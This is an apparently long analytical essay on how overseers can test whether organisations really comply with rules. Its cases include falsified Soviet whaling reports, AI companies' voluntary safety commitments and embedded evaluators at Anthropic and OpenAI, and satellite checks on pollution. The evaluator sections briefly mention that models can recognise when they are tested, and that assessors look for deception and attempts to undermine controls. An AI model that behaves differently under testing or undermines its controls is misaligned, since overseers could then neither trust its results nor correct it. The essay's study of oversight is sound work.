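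By 1962–63 the commission had restored a limit of 15,000 units, and the five main whaling countries had divided it among themselves. The Soviet share was 3,000, according to Statistics Norway. Soviet fleets actually took 4,353, but the true total for all countries was only 12,844. The overall limit was so high that the industry stayed below it even though the Soviet Union exceeded its quota by 45%.

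The Dutch had delayed the agreement by demanding a larger share. They received 900 units and caught 457 that season. The treaty text in *Supplementary Arrangements for the Regulation of Antarctic Pelagic Whaling* granted them extra units if they caught at least 75% of their quota.

### What the Soviet Union concealed

Rules that protected particular species required much more of the Soviet fleets, which secretly broke them. Ivashchenko and Clapham compare the reported and true Soviet catches in the Antarctic from 1946 to 1986.

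| Species | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Blue and pygmy blue | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| All species, including others | 185,768 | 338,336 |

Soviet whalers killed at least 190,183 whales in the North Pacific between 1948 and 1979, but the Soviet Union reported 169,638, according to Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell in *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific*. Worldwide, it left almost 180,000 whales out of its reports. It also reported more Antarctic fin whales than its crews had killed. Nobody has established why, but it may have been to account for products from species it could not admit to catching.

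Two Soviet fleets killed about 25,000 humpbacks in the Antarctic in two seasons, from 1959 to 1961. Shore stations in Australia and New Zealand then closed because there were too few whales left to catch.

The managerial school's usual explanations don't fit these violations. Soviet planners set production targets without regard to whale numbers, and crews that met them earned bonuses of 25 to 60% of their salary. A good season often meant a higher target the next year. Government inspectors sailed with the fleets and knew the rules. In 1966, inspectors on one North Pacific fleet recorded that 73% of its catch violated the rules. When inspectors on the same fleet imposed strict penalties in 1968, the fleet fell well short of its production target, and the ministry told the inspectors to help the fleet meet it.

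The overall limit became much stricter after independent scientists assessed the whale populations. It was cut from 15,000 units to 10,000 in 1963 (Jahn, Bergersen and Vangstein 1964), and by 1965–66 it was 4,500. In 1968–69 the Soviet Antarctic fleets had a quota of less than 1,000 units and took 2,674. Their catch had fallen since 1962–63, but their quota had fallen faster, so they now exceeded it by more than 160%. Downs and colleagues would expect cheating to become more serious when a rule demands more but enforcement doesn't improve.

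Many people in the industry suspected the Soviet Union of false reporting. Its data on catch rates and whale lengths looked so odd that the commission's scientists ignored most of them. Researchers had fired numbered tags into humpbacks, and Soviet ships reported finding two of them in a sperm whale and a fin whale. But the commission had no procedure for one member to report another's violations, and members feared that an open accusation would drive the Soviet Union out of the agreement. Norway proposed international observers in 1954. The Soviet Union helped delay them until 1972, and some false reporting continued even after that.

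The real catches are known because biologists on the ships recorded them. According to *Science*, the biologists gave their data to officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, who prepared a false set of records for the commission. Several biologists secretly protected the real records. One of them, Dimitri Tormosov, saved nearly 60,000 pages, each describing a single whale. According to the foreword to Berzin's *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*, the Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov revealed the deception to 1,500 scientists in Galveston, Texas, in November 1993. Researchers later reconstructed the catches from these records, interviews and declassified industry reports.

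The recovered records also exposed false reports by Japan. Until 1972, whalers could not legally kill sperm whales shorter than 11.6 metres. Clapham and Ivashchenko (2016), in *Stretching the truth*, found that Japan had reported that 98% of the females it caught in the Southern Hemisphere from 1960 to 1971 met that minimum. In the true records of a Soviet fleet that hunted in similar waters, 2.8% of females did. Japan had also reported 88.5% of its females as between 11.6 and 12 metres long, much as Gujarat's auditors reported pollution just below the limit.

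After international observers arrived in 1972, the share of females in Japan's catch that met the old minimum length fell to 9.1%. The observers may not be the only reason the figures became more accurate, because the commission also lowered the minimum to 9.2 metres that year, which gave crews less reason to exaggerate. Under either explanation, the earlier figure of 98% was false.

### A test for any rule

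An overseer can test whether a rule changes conduct by comparing how organisations behave before the rule, how they behave under it, and how similar organisations behave that it doesn't cover. The comparison has to use evidence other than compliance reports, because those can be false. The whaling commission's statistics would have shown Soviet fleets catching almost no humpbacks, when the fleets were secretly killing many.

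Suppose a new rule requires 100 companies to test their software. Seventy already did so before the rule, and all 100 do so two years later. Compliance is 100%, and a simple before-and-after comparison credits the rule with an increase of 30 companies. But among 100 similar companies outside the rule, the number that test rose from 65 to 90 over the same two years. The covered companies would probably have improved by about 25 without the rule, so its estimated effect is only five:

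(100 − 70) − (90 − 65) = 5.

Statisticians call this method *difference-in-differences*. It assumes that the two groups would have changed by about the same amount without the rule, which an overseer can partly check by comparing their trends in earlier years. The "before" figure should come from before companies expected the rule, because some may have started testing early to prepare. If companies outside the rule copy those under it, the comparison will understate the rule's effect.

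Voluntary rules are harder to test this way, because the companies that join may already have planned to improve. A legal threshold can provide a fairer comparison. If a law covers companies with at least 100 employees, those with 105 are probably much like those with 95, unless some have kept their staff below 100 to avoid the law.

A rule can also have an effect when those it covers keep acting as they did before. If companies outside the rule stop testing to save money while those under it continue, the rule has probably prevented a decline in testing. A rule that matches current practice may therefore require no change at first but become demanding later, when competition or rising costs make people want to abandon the practice. An overseer who finds that a rule has had no effect should repeat the comparison when following it becomes more expensive.

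## Voluntary commitments by AI companies

By July 2024, sixteen companies had signed the same eight AI commitments to the White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that each company had done what it promised. They found evidence for only about half of the items they checked, and no company had public evidence for every item.

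### Eight promises and thirty questions

The commitments fill three pages and mostly describe aims. Wang and colleagues turned them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. The averages below come from the full version of the paper, which differs slightly from the published one.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | To have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour | 35% |
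| Information sharing | To exchange information on risks with other companies and governments | 50% |
| Model weight security | To protect unreleased models from theft | 17% |
| Third-party reporting | To reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Watermarking | To help people recognise AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | To publish what their models can and can't do, and their risks | 64% |
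| Research on societal risks | To support work on safety, privacy and the protection of children | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | To support uses such as cancer detection, and public education about AI | 35% |

The researchers counted only what companies had deliberately published by December 31, 2024. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis, so each company controlled the evidence for its own score. For every pairing of a company and an indicator, they searched the company's main documents and then looked for more with an AI search tool. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 pairings. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

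Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the highest score, 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%. The average was 53%.

Companies did worst on the security of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on this commitment, and none earned all three of its points. (One passage in the published paper gives the average as 22.9%, but that is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and the other five earned at most two points each.)

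The first seven signatories scored an average of 69%, and the eight that signed two months later scored an average of 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's businesses better, which is the selection problem that Downs and colleagues described for treaties. For example, all 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which companies that want customers would do anyway.

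### One promise, from wording to score

In the third commitment, companies promise, among other things, to establish "a robust insider threat detection program", meaning a system for noticing when an employee tries to steal or leak a model. This protection should match what each company gives its most valuable trade secrets.

The researchers turned this into one indicator and searched for public documents about such a programme. Anthropic earned the point because its safety policy indicated it had an insider risk programme. The other 15 companies scored zero. The researchers found no evidence specific to Nova, Amazon's leading family of models.

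Anthropic earned a second point for describing its security practices for model weights. It missed the third, for limiting who can access the weights, because its policy covered access controls without specifically mentioning the weights. It therefore scored two out of three, or 67%, on the commitment.

A point on the insider indicator establishes little. Anthropic's document was evidence that a programme existed, but not that it was robust or matched the protection of trade secrets, as the company had promised. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate document. A large technology company could monitor its staff closely without disclosing it, partly because a detailed description would help a thief.

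### Easy points and loose wording

The high average for watermarking is partly due to the scoring. Companies whose main models produced no sound or images received all four points by default. Cohere, which makes language models for businesses, received 13 of the 30 points, including these four. Excluding that commitment lowers Cohere's score from 43% to 35% (9 of 26) and Anthropic's from 80% to 77%.

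Other points were easy to earn because the promises were vague. Companies had promised to work on "protecting children", but the White House hadn't said how much work was enough. Meta earned the point by partnering with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. Wang and colleagues chose to credit any constructive step that met a minimum standard, and they question whether promises this broad mean much.

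Bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find flaws, raised the same problem earlier. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta had bounty programmes that left out important problems, such as ways to trick a model into helping with misuse. Stein-Perlman thought even such a programme "arguably complies" with the companies' promises.

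Stein-Perlman also said that OpenAI broke the promise by excluding problems with its models from its bounty. Yet Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for this commitment, using evidence from up to five months later. OpenAI may have widened its programme by then, or the assessors may have interpreted the promise differently. No one, including the White House, was responsible for deciding which interpretation was right.

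The original commitments did not make clear which models they covered. The text that seven companies signed in July 2023 applied to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company that stayed slightly behind its best competitor could argue that it never built such a model. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring each company on its leading model.

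### What a missing document means

Companies may have done work that this method misses because they didn't publish it. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required them to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven and still score zero on them.

Wang and colleagues concede this and accept that some secrecy about security is justified. But they argue that companies that make high-profile public promises and say they support transparency should expect outsiders to judge them on what they disclose. They also point out that at least one company had disclosed something relevant to each security indicator, so the others could probably say more without helping thieves.

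That is a good reason to want disclosure, but a disclosure score doesn't measure conduct. On weight security, the companies earned 8 of 48 possible points. If they were also doing half of what the other 40 points covered but hadn't disclosed it, their real score would be 58% instead of 17%. The scores can also be too high, since the researchers relied on company documents without testing whether they were true.

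The objection doesn't apply to the commitment to report publicly, because a company that publishes nothing has broken that commitment. The average score for it was still only 64%, so unpublished work can't explain all of the missing points, although it may explain most of those for security.

Another approach is to ask the companies. According to Wang and colleagues, a journalist at MIT Technology Review did this in 2024, and six of the first seven signatories answered. Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) invited companies to describe practices that a panel of experts would consider when rating their safety efforts. A survey can reveal unpublished work, but it again relies on the companies' word, and this survey's invitation described it as a chance to "showcase" what they do.

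Companies have judged their own compliance with these commitments generously. Meta said it had met the promise to share information by publishing material about its models, although Wang and colleagues counted only sharing that went beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme without saying that it covered AI. Anthropic more usefully published a page that matched each commitment to the steps it had taken. Such a page gives critics specific claims to check, though it doesn't prove that the steps are adequate.

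### The election accord

In February 2024, technology companies announced another voluntary agreement at the Munich Security Conference, this time on deceptive AI content about elections. To assess what the signatories had done, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked them in December 2024 to describe their actions on each numbered commitment. It asked those that had also signed the White House commitments to cover both agreements.

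The Brennan Center told companies that it would use their replies and earlier written statements, including their answers to a US senator, to evaluate whether they had fulfilled their commitments. This evidence was broader than a search of company websites, but it still came from the companies.

The replies varied in detail. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, answered the same day and mainly referred the Brennan Center to an update on its election preparations. The chip designer Arm described its work on technical standards for tracing the origin of digital content. Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon, listed tests, partnerships and invisible watermarks, and wrote that the company continued to invest in safety "in line with those commitments". Neither Arm nor Amazon mentioned a commitment it had not yet met.

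Google went through the White House commitments one by one. It listed its signing of the Seoul commitments under information sharing, and the election accord under labelling of AI-generated content. A company that signs several overlapping pledges can cite each as evidence that it is keeping another, even if it does little beyond signing.

Statements like these can show what tools a company built or which policies it changed, but not how many voters saw faked material or whether the accord reduced the amount of it. Outsiders would need data from the platforms to find that out, and the companies decide how much to release.

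### The Seoul commitments and company safety frameworks

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were easier to check in one respect, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model that it could not keep below the thresholds.

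Nine of the original 16 signatories had also made the White House commitments. The Seoul promise also covered companies from France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates. But the 60% publication rate in METR's list is from December 2025, ten months after the deadline.

That month, METR also updated its comparison of what the policies have in common. Most describe dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and how the company will test for them. They set out stronger security and limits on use for models that cross a threshold. Many also describe conditions under which the company would delay a model or stop developing it.

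Companies choose these thresholds themselves, and also decide which tests count and whether a model has passed them. Two companies could both comply fully with their own policies even if one accepted much more risk than the other, and a count of published policies would not show this difference.

The timing of a disclosure can lead to a dispute. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by making its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March before publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was keeping its commitments. No institution had the authority to decide which side was right.

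### When a company can rewrite its promise

A company that writes its own rule can change it before breaking it, an option few regulated companies have. Suppose a company promises in January that an outside team will test every new model before release. In June, the company is close to launching a model, but the testers need another month. On June 10 it amends its policy to require outside tests "where practicable", and on June 12 it releases the model. The release complies with the policy in force that day, even though it breaks the promise the company made in January.

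In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a much more important promise, its unilateral commitment to pause the training of more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up. The commitment had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace, which could leave the world less safe. It said it would publish regular reports on the risks from its models and seek outside review of some of them.

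Chris Painter of METR told Transformer in 2024 that the industry would eventually need "external assessments with teeth". When Anthropic later changed its policy, Painter told Time magazine that the decision was understandable, but he worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

Anthropic's argument has some merit, since a pause by one company might only change who builds the next model. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company. If competition is enough to justify withdrawing the promise, outsiders never had much reason to rely on it.

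Anthropic did, however, announce and explain the change. Companies that never promised to pause had nothing to withdraw, so a list of broken or weakened promises would make them look better than Anthropic. Critics who punish only companies that revise ambitious promises may encourage all companies to make modest ones.

### Promises and laws in late 2026

Companies now make safety promises under a mix of pledges, laws and private agreements. These differ most in who can decide that a company has failed to keep its promises.

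| Arrangement | Who decides whether a company has met it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord of September 2026 | The company, with auditors or evaluators it engages | Company statements, and whatever the evaluators publish |
| EU code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office | Who has signed, and summaries of some safety documents |
| California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general and the courts | Each large developer's framework, the reasons for changes to it, and reports on new models |
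| Evaluators at Anthropic | The evaluators judge the risks, and Anthropic decides what to do about them | The evaluators' reports, apart from redactions |
| Assessors at OpenAI | Each assessor, within a scope agreed with OpenAI | The assessors' reports, apart from redactions, and their account of the limits on their work |

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that President Trump and six AI companies signed a new voluntary accord on September 29, 2026. The accord calls for internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards. According to *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026), it is "morally binding" and leaves room for federal legislation later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up some of its terms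 as "police yourselves".

The accord goes beyond the 2023 commitments by calling for independent audits. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A moral obligation alone gives no one the power to publish a critical finding, but if the board gains that power and access to the audits, the companies will no longer be the only judges of their own compliance.

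The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary in a narrower sense. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but the EU's AI Act binds them either way. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets the Act's requirements. Meta declined to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both still have to satisfy the law by other means.

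Under the code, developers of the most capable models send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. The Act gave the Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can therefore compare a company's claims with evidence that the public never sees. But the code requires companies to publish summaries only when they help to assess or reduce serious risks, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether the AI Office has examined that evidence carefully.

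California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, turns some of the companies' promises into legal duties. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. They may not make materially false statements about their compliance. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In the incentive model, the law adds a penalty for falsely reporting compliance, which the White House commitments lacked.

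SB 53 largely leaves the content of the framework to the developer, though. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore drop a promise to pause without breaking this law, provided it explained the change. The requirement helps by making revisions visible, but it doesn't prevent them.

Loose wording can also protect a developer that hasn't revised anything. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as high. The group argued that OpenAI's framework then required safeguards against the model acting against its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require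 those safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods.

OpenAI may well have meant that. But it wrote the sentence, applied it to its own product and then explained what it meant, which is more control than a company normally has over a legal duty. The allegation doesn't establish a breach, and the Midas Project can't sue OpenAI under SB 53 because only the attorney general can.

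### METR inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators used to test a finished model shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that this misses too much. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it, and safety depends on both the model and how the company monitors it. Some models can also tell when someone is testing them. Evaluators who work inside the company can examine its records, training and procedures.

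Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that every leading developer admit such evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so unilaterally. The evaluators would check whether a company kept to its safety practices and commitments, and would report incidents. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six members, with desks and equipment in Anthropic's offices.

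Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require redactions. In an earlier exercise, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

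Redactions mattered much more in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

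Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, and the secrecy may even improve safety if it slows a race. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they can't examine. That is better than having only Anthropic's word, because METR saw the evidence and has less to gain from a favourable conclusion. METR was also free to reveal how much was missing, so readers can know that the published evidence is incomplete.

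An outside review can also change what a company tells the public. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of AI automating research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version along lines anticipated in METR's updated review. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), its reviewers saw five passages missing from the public report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. A researcher with only the public report could not have done the same review.

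Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic to act as a check on it. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges writes that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

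Anthropic says that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. Those rules address the problem of companies paying their own auditors, but they don't cover friendship. They also don't address Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. Amodei compared the arrangement to bank supervision, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. If METR published something damaging and Anthropic ended the agreement, outsiders would at least notice. That might deter Anthropic, though it is hard to know how strongly until METR has something damaging to publish.

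### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on September 12 to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise.

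OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the accord. The pledge is harder to meet, since a company can engage an outside evaluator without giving it an employee's access. OpenAI could therefore accurately report complying with the accord while leaving the pledge unmet.

Each assessor has its own task. METR will look for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against developers' intentions, in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz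 compares to contract work. It will publish some findings, but its role is more to help OpenAI than to check on it.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer assessment, in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

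A further restriction is that Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo can confirm this from the logs, it can report it. If there are no logs and OpenAI declines to confirm the account, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence that is hardest to find in documents.

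Apollo regards its right to describe limits on its access as essential, and may soon need to use it. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits could prevent Apollo from determining whether the models can act against users, or whether safeguards would catch them if they did. If Apollo reports that it found no such behaviour, readers will need to know which models and records it was allowed to examine.

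## When universal compliance is real and how to test for it

Some perfect compliance records are true, and outsiders can confirm them independently. The US Acid Rain Program, which limits sulphur dioxide from power stations, is a well-documented case. EPA's *Progress Report* gave a compliance rate of 100% for 2021, and the updated *Progress Report* (2023) gave the same rate for 2022.

### How the Acid Rain Program works

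Each year EPA issues a limited number of allowances, each permitting one ton of sulphur dioxide emissions. Companies can trade allowances or save them for later. After the year ends, every facility must hold at least one allowance for each ton it emitted. The 100% is the share of facilities that met this requirement. A plant can therefore comply without polluting less if it buys allowances from a plant that has cut its emissions.

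The rate is only as reliable as the figures for what each plant emitted. Schakenbach, Vollaro and Forte (2006), who all worked at EPA, explain how the agency obtains them in *Fundamentals of Successful Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification under a Cap-and-Trade Program*. Coal-burning units have instruments in the chimney that continuously measure the concentration of the gas and the speed of the flow. The owner must report emissions for every hour the unit runs, including start-ups and breakdowns. When a monitor isn't working properly, the owner must report a substitute figure, which becomes less favourable to the owner the more often the monitor has been out of action. An owner who neglects a monitor therefore ends up using allowances for pollution the plant may never have emitted.

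Once or twice a year, testers compare each monitor's readings with those from a separate reference method. If the monitor reads too low, the owner must apply a correction that raises the reported emissions. The owner employs or hires these testers, much as employers in New York City hire their bias auditors. But the owner must tell EPA and the state when a test will happen, so that officials can watch. A named person must also certify the data under threat of a fine or prison.

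EPA's software checks every quarterly report. The agency also audits some plants at random and others because their figures look odd, for example when the heat from a plant's fuel doesn't match the electricity it generated. It gives plants a program for checking their reports but doesn't share the one that selects plants for audit.

A plant that is short of allowances pays an automatic penalty, generally without a court case, and must make up the missing tons the following year. In 2004, the owners of four of the 3,391 units were short by a total of 465 tons. At $2,963 a ton, they owed about $1.4 million, though allowances to cover the shortage would have cost about $139,500.

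On its own, this penalty would give owners a reason to under-report, because it applies to excess emissions that appear in their own data. Cheap allowances removed most of that temptation. Hiding a ton saved an owner about $300, the price of an allowance, and risked prosecution for a false certificate. In the incentive model, compliance costs little and a lie is fairly likely to be discovered.

The four failures also make the record more believable, because they show that the programme could detect and publish a shortage. Schakenbach and colleagues put overall compliance at about 99% over the first decade.

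### What confirms the reports

A satellite can measure sulphur dioxide without help from power companies. *Multi-source SO2 emission retrievals and consistency of satellite and surface measurements* (Fioletov, McLinden and colleagues, 2017) calculates how much of the gas a satellite should have detected over the eastern United States and south-eastern Canada if the reported emissions were right. It then compares this with what the satellite did detect from 2005 to 2015, after removing a regional bias from the satellite data. Across map squares one degree wide, the correlation was 0.91 and the best-fitting line had a slope close to 1. The calculated amounts also closely followed measurements at 50 monitoring stations on the ground.

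Sulphate in rain and snow over the eastern United States also fell, by 71% between 2000–2002 and 2019–2021, according to EPA's *2021 Power Sector Programs* (2023). Monitored lakes and streams in New England and the Adirondack and Catskill mountains have become better able to neutralise acid since 1990.

These measurements confirm the total better than they confirm each plant's report. A map square is roughly 100 kilometres across, so a small plant could have misreported without affecting the comparison. The measurements also can't show how much of the improvement came from this programme, because other federal rules limited the same gas.

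Chimney monitors alone don't guarantee honest figures. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) examined Chinese coal plants that had similar instruments. In July 2014 the limit on sulphur dioxide fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most areas, and to 50 in the most polluted and populous ones. The researchers compared monitor data with satellite data for relatively isolated plants, where other sources would interfere least.

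| New limit | Fall according to the plants' monitors | Fall according to the satellite |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 32.5% | 20.8% |
| 50 | 51% | Close to zero |

(These percentages are on a logarithmic scale, which exaggerates large falls. The 51% is about 40% in ordinary terms.)

The satellite also picks up other sources nearby, so it should show a smaller fall than the monitors, but still a noticeable one. Plants under the strictest limit had the most to gain from false readings, and earlier research had found that local officials took too little part in testing the monitors and could not inspect enough sites. The evidence is limited because the comparison uses only 35 isolated plants across both kinds of area.

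In the strict areas, the same plants reported that the share of hours within the limit fell from 100% to about 50% after the deadline. The earlier 100% had depended on a limit eight times as high.

### The banned gas that came back

The Montreal Protocol is a treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers used to make insulating foam. Countries report their own production to the treaty's secretariat, and reported production of CFC-11 had been near zero since 2006. In 2018, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues showed in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that somebody was probably making it again.

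They had measured the gas in the air at remote sites around the world. The amount in the atmosphere changes each year by what people emit minus what sunlight and chemistry destroy, so

E = ΔB + B/τ,

where E is the year's emissions, B is the amount in the atmosphere, ΔB is its change over the year and τ is the gas's average lifetime, which they took as 57.5 years. Suppose the atmosphere holds 5,750 units. It destroys about 100 units a year, so if the total falls by 50, people must have emitted 50. If it falls by only 30, they emitted 70. A slower decline therefore means higher emissions, unless the rate of destruction has changed.

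The concentration fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017. Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions had risen from about 54,000 to 67,000 tonnes a year.

They considered several innocent explanations. Old foam and equipment still leaked CFC-11, but the share that leaked each year would have had to double over 15 years. Demolishing old buildings should release the gas slowly, and in rich countries first, but US emissions had fallen. Changes in the upper atmosphere were a more plausible explanation, and the researchers' more detailed models suggested that they could account for up to half of the estimated increase. But those models reproduced the widening gap in CFC-11 levels between the northern and southern hemispheres only if emissions had risen. CFC-11 levels in autumn air over Hawaii had also begun to rise and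 fall with those of other pollutants from East Asia.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, then traced at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern mainland China. Their method could not identify the industry responsible. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* mentions reports by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency and the New York Times that Chinese foam manufacturers were using the gas, and says Chinese authorities had closed some illegal plants.

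Global emissions then fell by 26% in a single year, to about their 2008–2012 level, according to *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021). *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) used data from stations in South Korea and Japan and found that eastern China's emissions had also returned to their earlier level. The drop came before the pandemic, and Montzka and colleagues think stricter enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused it.

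Chinese inspections in 2018 and 2019 found much less CFC-11 production than the air measurements implied. The inspection results alone would have made the problem look minor. The air measurements left gaps too, since nobody has identified the source of the rest of the increase. Between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of unreported CFC-11 may still be in foam, where it will leak for years.

### What these regimes had that self-reports lack

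Both regimes had evidence that violators would have found hard to control. The stations detected CFC-11 without the producers' cooperation, or even their names. But their data could not identify individual violators, and about five years passed between the start of the CFC-11 increase and its publication. EPA could identify the four units that were short because it had a reading for each unit.

EPA also had an almost complete list of the plants it needed to monitor. The Acid Rain Program covers fossil-fuel generating units above a certain size. It is much harder for an owner to argue that a power station is something else than for an agency to argue that a score doesn't "assist" a decision.

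The treatment of missing data is the easiest feature to copy. In the federal AI inventory, an agency that leaves a safeguard field blank may look no worse than one that admits it has no safeguard. An overseer could publish every unexplained blank for a deployed system as "safeguard not shown". Agencies would then have a reason to fill in the field, just as power companies have a reason to repair their monitors.

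A rule can come before good ways to measure compliance with it. In 1993, few plants measured the flow of gas in their chimneys, and the EPA didn't know whether monitors could do so accurately. It field-tested several types, allowed an error of 15% until the end of 1999 and then required 10%. Many people who commented on the proposal thought that impossible, but in 2000 the average error was 3.3%. Tests of AI systems might improve similarly if developers had a fixed target and several years to reach it, though fairness or deception is harder to define than gas flow.

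Using software leaves behind contracts, invoices, login records, decision letters and appeals. An overseer who receives a unanimous report of compliance can use these records to test it in five ways.

### Check a random sample

The overseer lists everyone who should have reported, including those who declared nothing, and picks some at random. An inspector then examines each one's actual conduct. At a benefits agency, the inspector could look through contracts, ask caseworkers what appears on their screens and follow a few real claims.

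If a share p are in violation, and an inspection always finds a violation, then m inspections all come back clean with probability (1 − p)^m. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest violation rate reasonably consistent with m clean inspections, about 3/m. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who reported no complications in their operations.

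| Clean checks | Violation rate still possible (95% upper bound) |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 60 | about 5% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |

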